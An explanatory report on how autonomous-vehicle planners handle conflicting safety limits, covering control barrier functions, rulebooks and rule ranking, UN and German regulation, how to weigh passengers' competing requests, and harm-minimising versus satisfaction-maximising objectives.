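A control barrier function limits how fast the car may approach the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The designer picks a function *h* that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may use only commands that keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*αh*, where *α* is a positive constant, so the closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the car starts in a safe state and a permitted command always exists, it stays safe.

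If a car is 12 metres behind a cyclist riding at a steady speed, and the minimum gap is 2 metres, *h* is 10 metres. With *α* at 0.5 per second, the car may close in at up to 5 metres per second now, and at up to 1 metre per second when *h* has fallen to 2 metres. Following that limit takes braking of 2.5 m/s² at first, which is easy. With *α* at 1 per second, the car could close in at 10 metres per second and would have to brake at 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually manage on a dry road. The proof would still be correct, but the car could not brake as hard as it requires. The usual remedy is to include the stopping distance in *h*, much as RSS includes it in the gap.

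Engineers often use a barrier function as a filter, which takes the planner's command and finds the nearest one that meets the condition. A safety supervisor with a fallback manoeuvre is cruder. It lets a command through only if the car could still carry out its fallback safely afterwards, for instance by braking to a stop in its lane. If the next command fails that test, the supervisor starts the fallback it has already checked. The guarantee holds even when the planner makes mistakes, including when the planner is a neural network that nobody can inspect, but it depends on the supervisor's sensors, predictions and fallback working correctly.

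The supervisor also has to predict collisions far enough ahead. In the simulations by Mo and colleagues, it intervenes when it predicts a collision within 1.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the top speed in the simulations, a stationary obstacle is then 37.5 metres away. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 8.3 m/s² with no delay, which is close to the limit of the tyres. Highway traffic ahead is usually moving, which leaves more room to brake than a stopped lorry would.

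### When no manoeuvre satisfies every limit

Safety limits can conflict. Suppose a car is halfway past a cyclist who swerves towards it, just as a van approaches in the other lane. The car must keep at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist and 1 metre from the van, but only 2.1 metres are available for the two gaps combined. A solver that treats both limits as hard constraints returns no plan.

Slack variables are the standard remedy. The planner may fall short of each limit by some amount, its slack, and pays a penalty for it. The slacks here must add up to 0.4 metres, and the form of the penalty decides who loses them:

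- Squared penalties with equal weights take 0.2 metres from each.
- Squared penalties with three times the weight on the cyclist take 0.1 metres from the cyclist and 0.3 from the van.
- Linear penalties with any extra weight on the cyclist take all 0.4 metres from the van.
- Linear penalties with equal weights leave the choice to the solver, since every split costs the same.

When an emergency makes it impossible to satisfy every hard constraint, a planner that relaxes them with slack penalties can end up minimizing a weighted sum of violations. If those penalties are in the same objective as the passengers' preferences, the preferences can also affect which constraints are violated and by how much, unless the penalties are large enough to be exact. A least-violation planner prevents this by first finding the smallest possible violation and then using preferences only to choose among the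 plans that achieve it.

RSS is designed to avoid some conflicts. Its rule for following sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each road user ahead, so a car that keeps to the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would fail if the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake and accelerate at once. The drawback is that the rule for following requires nothing of a driver who is about to be hit from behind.

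The last resort is usually a minimal-risk stop, in which the vehicle ends the trip and stops somewhere reasonably safe. United Nations regulators call the result a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 listed collisions, faults, remote termination and failed handovers to a human among the reasons for entering this condition, and raised open questions about how to define it and assess its risk. Stopping can also endanger people elsewhere. An opinion article in Streetsblog in November 2026 gives the example of an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear an intersection, and argues that regulators should test a vehicle's safe default actions as well as its ordinary driving.

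### How a specification fails

A car can obey every limit in its specification and still do something dangerous if the relevant limit is missing. The questionnaire used by Lim and colleagues covers how far ahead or behind other vehicles should be, but not the sideways gap to a cyclist. Their planner has a separate constraint against collisions, but that constraint would still allow the car to pass a cyclist at 0.6 metres.

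A limit can also have the wrong threshold. In the cyclist example, a minimum clearance of 0.5 metres allows the close pass, while a minimum of 1.6 metres also forbids the later pass, leaving the car behind the bicycle. German law requires at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them, so the later pass would be legal in a town but illegal outside it.

Thresholds that classify situations can also be wrong. Lim and colleagues count another vehicle as changing lanes once its heading is at least 8 degrees off the direction of the road. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour that moves 3.5 metres sideways in four seconds is only about 3 degrees off that direction on average, so their planner would classify much or all of an ordinary lane change as driving straight.

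Data can help to choose a threshold, but rarely one that separates dangerous from normal driving without errors. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission presentation that reports tests of simple warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The time to collision scored 0.832. These scores are good for single measures, but any cut-off would still miss some crashes or raise some false alarms.

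Some safety constraints apply to the planner but not to the fallback. For example, the planner may have to leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, but if the supervisor's emergency swerve checks only for collisions with cars, it could hit the cyclist. The robotaxi company Cruise shut down its operations after one of its cars hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Pulling over is generally a sensible fallback, but the system needs to check first that no one is under the car.

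Finally, a specification can limit the vehicle's motion but fail to cover commands from the cabin. Limits on speed, distance and acceleration don't prevent a passenger from opening a parked car's door into a cyclist's path, or a voice assistant from switching off the headlights on a dark road. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that passengers in a driverless car could press a brake pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system.

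A request to take over the driving is also a cabin command. The wording of the new United Nations rules could suggest that a system must begin handing over control whenever the user asks. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a change so that a system that relies on a human as backup would begin the handover only if it determined that the person was available to drive.

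### Duties, consequences and thresholds

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton related the engineer's choice between constraints and costs to ethical theory. They argued that a constraint resembles a duty in deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong regardless of their results, while a cost resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. On this reading, "do not hit a cyclist" is a constraint, while travel time and smoothness are costs. Traffic law is harder to classify, because drivers commonly cross a solid centre line to get around an obstruction, and a car that treated the line as an absolute duty could get stuck behind a parked van.

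The comparison between safety constraints and moral duties is useful, but it fits some constraints better than others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is close to a duty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the duty of care in tort law, and it specifies how the car must behave without guaranteeing that nobody will be hurt. A chance constraint on collisions also sets a limit the car must respect, as a duty does, but the limit applies to the predicted probability of a consequence. The mathematical form doesn't settle whether a requirement is a duty, because a large enough penalty can select the same manoeuvre as a constraint.

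Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar idea to whole fleets. In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he criticised the view that an automated vehicle is safe enough once it causes less harm overall than human drivers. Suppose a fleet cuts road deaths from 100 to 50 but raises pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. The fleet causes less harm overall, but pedestrians are worse off. Koopman also imagines a manufacturer that claims the right to ignore traffic laws because its cars kill half as many people, and points out that nobody gives that right to human drivers who have never crashed.

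He therefore wants developers to satisfy several constraints before they optimise anything. Net risk, the risk shifted onto vulnerable people, the rate of negligent driving and the rate of specific dangerous behaviours must all be acceptably low. The vehicle must also conform reasonably well to legal and social norms on ethics and equity. A company that meets all of these constraints may optimise whatever it likes, including profit. Most of the constraints are statistics over many trips, so a planner cannot check them for a single manoeuvre. Someone has to translate them into limits on clearance, speed and braking.

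Setting any safety threshold involves a trade-off, because whoever turns "acceptably low" into a number has to weigh safety against convenience, just as a weighted sum would. In RSS, for example, a following car would need a gap of 65.4 metres instead of 40.4 if it allowed for a leader that could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Larger gaps can also encourage bad driving. In a public comment reported in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, Maxim Vovenko warned that drivers who expect an automated car to be cautious may cut in front of it on purpose.

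Safety thresholds and weights both involve trade-offs, but they are not equivalent. A threshold settles the trade-off once, in advance, regardless of who is on board, and it can be published and disputed. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking parameters.

A planner that optimises up to a threshold will often end up exactly on it. A car that aims for 1.5 metres of clearance and misjudges distances by a few centimetres in either direction will be too close about half the time. A limit therefore needs a margin, and it makes sense to keep some reward for clearance above the minimum.

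### Which limits the law fixes

Regulators have so far fixed few of these numbers. The most ambitious text is the set of automated driving rules that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. The 1958 agreement requires countries to recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not.

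The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early November 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot apply before late January 2027.

The draft imposes duties but sets hardly any thresholds for driving. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, a system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system must aim to make it less severe. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than meet quantitative performance requirements. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*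 (2026) record the same preference for audits, safety cases and monitoring over strict pass/fail tests. Numbers do appear in places, such as a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into an annex table, but this entry does not set a required gap.

Regulators have set such a gap in an older, narrower regulation. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead at 60 kilometres per hour. The RSS formula gives 30.2 metres at that speed with the braking values used above.

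A British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan has asked how the new rules should apply to end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect. The European Union's own approval rules, published in EUR-Lex, likewise require manufacturers to show that a system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

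IEEE 2846, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2022, lists what a safety model like RSS should make assumptions about in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not prescribe values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers could both follow it and still set quite different gaps between vehicles.

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated vehicle must drive. Its safety standards mostly concern equipment, and federal law requires them to be specific and objective, which fits poorly with a safety case. They require a new car to be able to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres, an average deceleration of at least 5.5 m/s², so the 4 m/s² assumed for the follower is modest on a dry road. In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless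 cars but keeping the stopping distances.

NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is also paying for a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA announced the consortium on 30 July 2026, so if it runs for the full three years, it would still be collecting data at Morrison's target date.

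## How rules and people are put in order of priority

When a car cannot follow all its rules at once, its planner has to break some of them. Engineers can rank the rules in advance to determine which ones. They can also rank the people who give the car instructions, so that it can act when two passengers want different things. If a designer mixes up these two rankings, a passenger's status can determine how much room the car gives a cyclist.

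### Strict priority, step by step

To apply strict priority, a planner needs a measure of violation for each rule. For a clearance rule, this could be the number of metres missing, with zero meaning that the manoeuvre obeys the rule. The planner then works down the ranking:

1. It finds the smallest violation of the top rule that any available manoeuvre can achieve.
2. It keeps only the manoeuvres that achieve this minimum, and finds the smallest violation of the next rule among them.
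3. It does the same for each lower rule, then uses ordinary goals such as speed to choose among whatever is left.

A numerical solver rarely hits a minimum exactly, so in practice the planner allows a tiny tolerance at each step.

In the earlier example, the car should leave 1.5 metres beside the swerving cyclist and 1 metre beside the oncoming van, but it has only 2.1 metres in total, which is 0.4 metres too little. If the cyclist's rule ranks higher, the car leaves the cyclist the full 1.5 metres and the van 0.6 metres. If the van's rule ranks higher, the car leaves the van the full 1 metre and the cyclist 1.1 metres.

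Strict priority can give absurd results when the wrong rule is at the top. If only 1.5 metres were available, ranking the cyclist's clearance first would leave no gap for the van, and the car would scrape an oncoming vehicle rather than pass the cyclist a centimetre closer. A designer can prevent this by putting a rule against collisions, with a margin for error, above both clearance rules.

### Rulebooks

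*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible kind of ranking developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule is a function that gives a violation score to a possible outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a car that faces only bad outcomes must still choose the least bad one.

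A lot therefore depends on how each rule measures violations. With a limit of 45 kilometres per hour, a yes-or-no rule gives the same score to a car that does 46 for one second and a car that does 90 for a minute. Multiplying the seconds over the limit by the greatest excess in kilometres per hour gives scores of 1 and 2,700. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

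Designers can rank one rule above another, give the two equal rank, or leave them incomparable by not specifying how they relate. An outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the designers rank every rule above or below every other, this definition gives strict priority.

Censi and colleagues illustrate an incomplete ranking of rules with a car that meets an obstacle and has four options. It can stay blocked, squeeze past within its lane, cross the lane boundary to leave more room, or do the same by a longer route. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Clearance and lane keeping fall in between and are not ranked against each other. Staying blocked is therefore the worst option, and the longer detour is worse than the shorter one, but the choice between squeezing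 past and the shorter detour is left open. A designer can settle it by ranking clearance above lane keeping, which favors the shorter detour, or lane keeping above clearance, which favors squeezing past.

When two rules have equal rank, a designer may merge them into one using any formula that increases with the violation of each, such as a weighted sum. A designer can therefore use weights to trade off rules of equal rank against each other, but not against a higher-ranked rule.

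Censi and colleagues think that national regulations should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, after public debate, and that developers should fill in the rest. They prove that ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others never reverses a preference that the rulebook already expresses.

When another passenger gets in, ranking passengers' wishes below safety protects cyclists from the newcomer's wishes, but it doesn't protect the wishes of the people already on board. If they all prefer one of two equally safe routes and the newcomer prefers the other, giving the newcomer's wishes equal rank with theirs means the rulebook no longer ranks either route above the other. To preserve the earlier preference, the rulebook has to rank the newcomer's wishes last.

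A ranking can also take blame into account. In another example from the same paper, a car is about to hit an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This choice is reasonable here, but a strict ranking by fault goes further than most people would want, because it would also make the car choose a severe crash caused by someone else over a light bump that was its own fault.

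### Ranked classes of equal rules

An incomplete ranking of rules can leave a controller unable to choose between two trajectories. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by putting every rule into a class and ranking the classes, so that any two trajectories can be compared. The better trajectory is the one whose highest-ranked broken rule is in a lower class. If both trajectories' highest-ranked broken rules are in the same class, the better one is the one with the smaller worst violation in that class.

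In the example, the top class contains a rule against collisions, the middle class contains lane keeping and the speed limit, and the bottom class contains comfort. Trajectory a involves a collision, so it ranks below b and c, which don't. The worst violation in the middle class is 0.35 for b and 0.4 for c, on a scale from 0 to 1, so b ranks first.

Because only the worst violation counts, a trajectory with violation scores of 0.35 on both lane keeping and speed would beat one with 0.4 on speed and 0 on lane keeping. Adding the scores would reverse the ranking, since 0.7 is more than 0.4. The definition also treats two trajectories as equivalent when their worst violations tie, even if one is more comfortable. Under ordinary strict priority, comfort would break the tie.

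Their controller also searches in a different order from the step-by-step method. It first tries to obey every rule. If that is impossible, it tries relaxing only the comfort class, then only the middle class, then both, and only then the rule against collisions. Three classes give eight combinations to try, and ten would give 1,024. The controller adds the squared violations of any relaxed rules to the objective, with larger weights for higher classes. The order in which it relaxes rules is therefore strict, but the size of each violation still depends on the weights.

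Xiao and colleagues also use the ranking to grade a drive afterwards. A trajectory fails if the software can find a better one. They note that this would fail a car for missing an alternative that was only slightly better, and suggest adding a grade such as "provisional pass".

### Ranking rules when the outcome is uncertain

A planner usually can't know what a pedestrian will do, so it has to compare how likely each manoeuvre is to break each rule. This makes strict priority harder to use. Almost every manoeuvre carries some small risk of a collision, and two manoeuvres rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the top rule alone would decide nearly every choice.

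*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the possible violations into one number, such as their average, the worst case, or a level that the violation stays within with a given probability. The rule's score is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. All manoeuvres whose risk doesn't exceed the threshold tie on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can affect the choice between them.

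In one example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. The top rule measures a collision by the square of the car's speed at impact. Lane keeping ranks next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Collision score if it happens | Average collision score |
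|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | none | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | none | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, but it also makes any collision less severe.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best for every choice of risk measure and threshold. Any of the four can be best without a change to the ranking. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, keeping the same speed is best because it breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, the car moves over if the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 metre, and otherwise stops. If the designer looks only at the worst case and accepts collision scores up to 200, the car slows down gently, unless the lane rule allows it to move over.

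Moving over seems to have little downside here partly because the example leaves out oncoming traffic. In the Romanian crash that inspired the example, a Tesla swerved around a person who had fallen onto the road, and the Tesla hit an oncoming car.

The method is also easier to define than to compute. According to Wongpiromsarn, existing planning algorithms for rulebooks can handle average violations that add up along the route, but other risk measures are harder. For example, violations of a rule about the worst moment of a pass do not add up this way.

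### Would a car that puts safety first ever move?

One expert warned that a car prioritizing zero risk might never move, which is also an objection to strict priority. In the cyclist example, strict priority on the safety score picks P, waiting behind the cyclist, because 10 is higher than 9, whatever the other scores are. The car would drop back another metre if that raised its safety score by even a hundredth of a point. It would not start a trip unless driving scored at least as well on safety as staying parked.

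The objection is slightly overstated, because stopping is not always safest. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, is in great danger. But it is correct that anything ranked below a finely graded safety score has little influence, because it matters only when options tie exactly on safety, which is rare.

A threshold solves this problem. Suppose any safety score of 8 or more meets the safety requirement. P and Q, the later pass, then tie because both meet it, while R, the close pass, falls 6 points short. The car chooses between P and Q by the occupants' average scores, and Q wins by 6.33 to 5.00. Two more hurried passengers would increase Q's lead. More carsick passengers could make P win, but no number of passengers of any kind could make the car choose R.

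The cost is that somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice can decide the manoeuvre.

| Safety score that counts as satisfied | Manoeuvre selected |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | R, the close pass |
| More than 2, up to 9 | Q, the later pass |
| More than 9 | P, waiting |

Any threshold above 2 and up to 9 selects Q, so the exact value does not matter much here. It would matter more with more options, because the planner ignores differences in safety among options that meet the threshold. If two such options scored 8 and 10 for safety, the planner would pick the 8 if passengers liked it even slightly more. If no option meets the threshold, the planner picks the one with the smallest shortfall, so it can always choose an option, which a hard constraint does not guarantee.

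Ignoring small differences in safety, instead of setting a fixed threshold, can make the planner's preferences circular. Suppose the planner treats two options as tied when their safety scores are within 1 point of each other, and the close pass (R) scores 8 for safety instead of 2. Q would then beat P, because their safety scores (9 and 10) count as tied and the occupants prefer Q. R would beat Q for the same reason. But P would beat R, because a 2-point difference is too large to ignore. The car would have no best option. A fixed threshold avoids this, and Wongpiromsarn proves that risk-aware rulebooks never produce circular preferences.

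The objection therefore works against strict priority on a raw safety score but not against strict priority with a threshold.

### Whose request comes first

Once the safety rules exclude the close pass, A (who is in a hurry) and B still prefer passing later to waiting, while C (who is carsick) prefers to wait. A rulebook that doesn't rank their wishes provides no basis for deciding between these options, so a designer needs a way to rank the passengers or combine their wishes.

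An automated car could give authority to the driver, the owner or the person who booked the ride. The main argument for this is that someone responsible for a trip should, it seems fair to say, have some control over it. The community rules of the former robotaxi operator Cruise (2023), for example, made customers responsible for any ride requested through their accounts. If the driver, owner and booker are three different people, a designer can divide authority by subject, so that the owner sets a top speed, the booker sets the destination and the driver can take over the controls.

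Passengers with no formal authority, such as a guest, a child, or an employee whose company booked the ride, are at a disadvantage. Someone who books a ride but isn't on board can ask for a fast trip without feeling the car sway. Authority is also easy to fake if the car can't tell who is giving an instruction, which is a particular problem for voice assistants. A passenger can borrow the account holder's phone or claim to have booked the ride.

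The car could instead rank passengers by need, putting a child or an ill passenger first on the grounds that a rough ride hurts them more. If C comes first, the car waits behind the cyclist. Compared with the later pass, C gains 2 points, while A loses 4 and B loses 2. A threshold can make this priority less strict too. If the car treated any score of 7 or more as good enough for C, the later pass would qualify, and the car would choose it because A and B prefer it.

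Under this rule, an ill passenger takes priority over a healthy one, even one who is about to miss a job interview. Ill passengers' needs can also conflict. For example, a passenger with chest pain may need to reach a hospital quickly while a carsick child needs a smooth ride. Passengers could exploit the rule by pretending to be ill, and checking their claims would require medical information that many would rather not give to a taxi company.

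**Turns.** Taking turns works well for people who often travel together. Two colleagues who share a car to work can each choose the driving style every other day, and over a month neither loses much. Strangers on a single trip have fewer turns to divide. Someone who gets off after two stops may never have one, and C gets little from a turn on a straight road if the bends come during A's. If passengers can choose when to use their turns, an experienced rider will save them for the stretches that matter. If new arrivals go first, a passenger may even gain by cancelling and booking again.

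A US patent application, *Consensus Determination System for Autonomous Vehicle Shared Ride Conditions* (2024), describes several ways to combine the preferences of strangers sharing a car. The car can adopt the majority's choice or average everyone's preferences. The average can give more weight to passengers who report motion sickness or have a long ride, and less to those with a poor rating. For noise, the application suggests using the lowest level any passenger wants. It also proposes games during the ride, with the winner choosing the setting. The system works out a new consensus when someone gets in or out.

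A majority vote can leave the same person losing every time, as C would against A and B. Following the quietest passenger lets one person overrule everyone else. Averaging gives passengers a reason to exaggerate. In one of the application's examples, four passengers ask for settings of 10, 5, 5 and 8, which average 7. If one of the two who want 5 asks for 1 instead, the average falls to 6, closer to what that passenger wants. Using the middle value instead of the average removes most of this incentive, because someone already below the middle cannot pull it down by asking for less.

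The application also describes choosing passengers who will get along. The first passenger picked up can become the "primary passenger", and the system then looks for others with matching preferences. This avoids some conflicts in the car by shifting them to the choice of whom to pick up. A passenger's preferences may include not travelling with children, so a parent could wait longer for a ride.

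*Consensus Determination System for Autonomous Vehicle Shared Ride Conditions* lists temperature, lighting, volume, music and the level of conversation as conditions to agree on, but not speed or overtaking. Averaging passengers' preferences works better for temperature than for driving manoeuvres. If one passenger wants 19 degrees and another wants 23, the cabin can be set to 21, but there is no safe midpoint between waiting behind a cyclist and passing.

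The table shows what some of these methods would choose in the cyclist example, with and without a safety threshold ranked above them.

| Who decides | No safety threshold | Safety score of at least 8 required first |
|---|---|---|
| A, who booked the ride | R, close pass | Q, later pass |
| C, who is ill | P, wait | P, wait |
| A and C in turn | R on A's turn, P on C's | Q on A's turn, P on C's |
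| Majority vote | R, close pass | Q, later pass |
| Average score | R, close pass | Q, later pass |

Without the threshold, the cyclist is safe only when C happens to be in charge.

### Being obeyed and being protected

A passenger who books a ride has a say in where the car goes and perhaps how fast it drives. Passengers can also give up their own comfort or let someone else choose the music. But they are not entitled to put other people, such as cyclists, at greater risk, because those people have not agreed to it.

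A designer can build this into a rulebook by giving each person the car might hurt a safety rule of equal rank and placing all of these rules above every request. Only the requests are ranked by person. Moving A from last to first can then change whether the car waits or passes later, but it can't bring back the close pass. To test a finished car, the designer can have the passengers swap roles and accounts and check that the minimum clearance stays the same.

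Being protected does not give someone the right to be obeyed. A child needs as much protection as anyone else in the car, but the car should keep its doors closed if the child asks it to open them in traffic.

Some passenger requests concern safety rather than comfort. A passenger recovering from spinal surgery who asks for gentle braking may be trying to avoid an injury, so the request falls under the safety rules. The car should weigh it as it weighs everyone else's safety, by the likelihood and severity of injury. Otherwise passengers could gain priority by describing a comfort preference as a medical need.

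Carmakers owe their customers seat belts, airbags and a car that works, none of which puts anyone outside the car at greater risk. A setting that makes passengers safer by making cyclists less safe is much harder to justify, even if a carmaker argues that it owes more to its customers than to strangers. Giving passengers and cyclists equal rank doesn't resolve every case. If hard braking would save a cyclist but might injure a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt, the designer still needs a way to compare the injuries.

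### The order in German law

Germany has put part of such a ranking into law. In 2016, the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, according to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

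The law firm summary *Germany Issues Ethics Report on Automated and Connected Cars*, by Hunton Andrews Kurth, explains that the rules give the protection of human life the highest priority in dangerous situations, and that a car must accept damage to property before injury to a person. In an unavoidable accident, the rules forbid any classification of people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. In the interview, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that cars should not decide on the basis of such characteristics, because "Human dignity is inviolable."

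The commission did not try to rank one life against another. BMVI calls such choices "dilemmatic decisions" and concludes that nobody can standardise them clearly. The rules forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. They also forbid people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't. This last rule comes closest to addressing how to weigh a passenger's safety against a bystander's, but it is less clear how it applies to a cyclist, who also takes part in traffic.

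In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance, giving the protection of human life "die höchste Priorität" (the highest priority). If it must choose between endangering different people's lives, it must apply "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting based on personal characteristics).

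In rulebook terms, the bill puts human life at the top and ranks everyone's life equally. Other interests come below life, but the bill does not rank them against each other, so the ranking is incomplete. A designer may combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, but the bill prohibits weights that depend on a person's characteristics. It does not specify whether two lives count for more than one life, or whether being a paying passenger is a personal characteristic.

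These provisions apply when harm is unavoidable, so they do not stop a car from setting off just because driving carries some risk. But a planner works with probabilities, and the bill sets no probability at which harm becomes unavoidable. It is therefore unclear whether the provisions apply when swerving would certainly damage a parked car and staying in lane carries a 3% chance of hitting a pedestrian.

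The ban on personal characteristics would apply only if a car had to choose whose life to endanger, so it also allows extra care in ordinary driving. German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. A car that gives a child on a bicycle more room is following those rules.

The bill also covers conflicts between traffic law and finishing the trip. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as the one against crossing a solid line, it must enter a minimal-risk state. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. Censi and colleagues would instead let the software choose which rule to break.

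The supervisor's authority is also limited. The Bundesregierung required the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal-risk state.

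## How minimising harm differs from maximising satisfaction

A law or rulebook can put human life above every other interest, but a planner that minimises harm must still quantify the danger each manoeuvre poses to each person and combine those numbers. A planner that maximises satisfaction must do the same for its users' satisfaction. The two objectives cover different people and treat gains and losses differently, so they can lead to different manoeuvres even when every prediction is correct.

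### What each objective measures

To maximise satisfaction, a planner predicts how well each manoeuvre would suit each user, averages over the possible outcomes, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest mean across users. For a single user, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, express this objective as the expected value of a utility function that describes the user's preferences. A cyclist's injury lowers this value only if the user cares about it, so satisfaction can rise even as the risk to somebody else increases.

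To minimise harm, a planner calculates *H*ⱼ(*m*), the expected harm to person *j* from manoeuvre *m*, for every affected person inside or outside the car. Expected harm is the probability of each possible injury multiplied by its severity, summed over all the injuries. The people counted can differ from those whose satisfaction is scored, because they include a sleeping child who may have no satisfaction score and exclude an absent user who has one.

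Minimising harm also requires a baseline, which maximising satisfaction does not. When the planner maximises satisfaction, adding 3 points to a user's score for every manoeuvre doesn't change which manoeuvre it chooses. Harm counts only losses, so the planner needs a baseline to measure them against. Someone who ends up better off than the baseline has zero harm, and their gain doesn't offset anyone else's injury.

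Expected harm in this form uses an uninjured person as its baseline. This baseline is simple, but it also counts injuries the car did nothing to cause, such as those of a cyclist who slips on ice while the car waits well behind.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens and colleagues measure harm against what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an algorithm that scores treatments only by survival rate would rank them equally. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it.

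They prove that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An action with 5 units of benefit and 4 of harm therefore ranks the same as one with 1 unit of benefit and no harm. To make an agent averse to harm, they subtract an extra λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, an action needs two units of benefit to offset each unit of harm.

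In a dosing model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. Driving may not have the same trade-off, but this result is a reason to check how much harm the last few points of satisfaction add.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. In one of the paper's examples, an automated car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The automated car steers into the safety fence and injures him.

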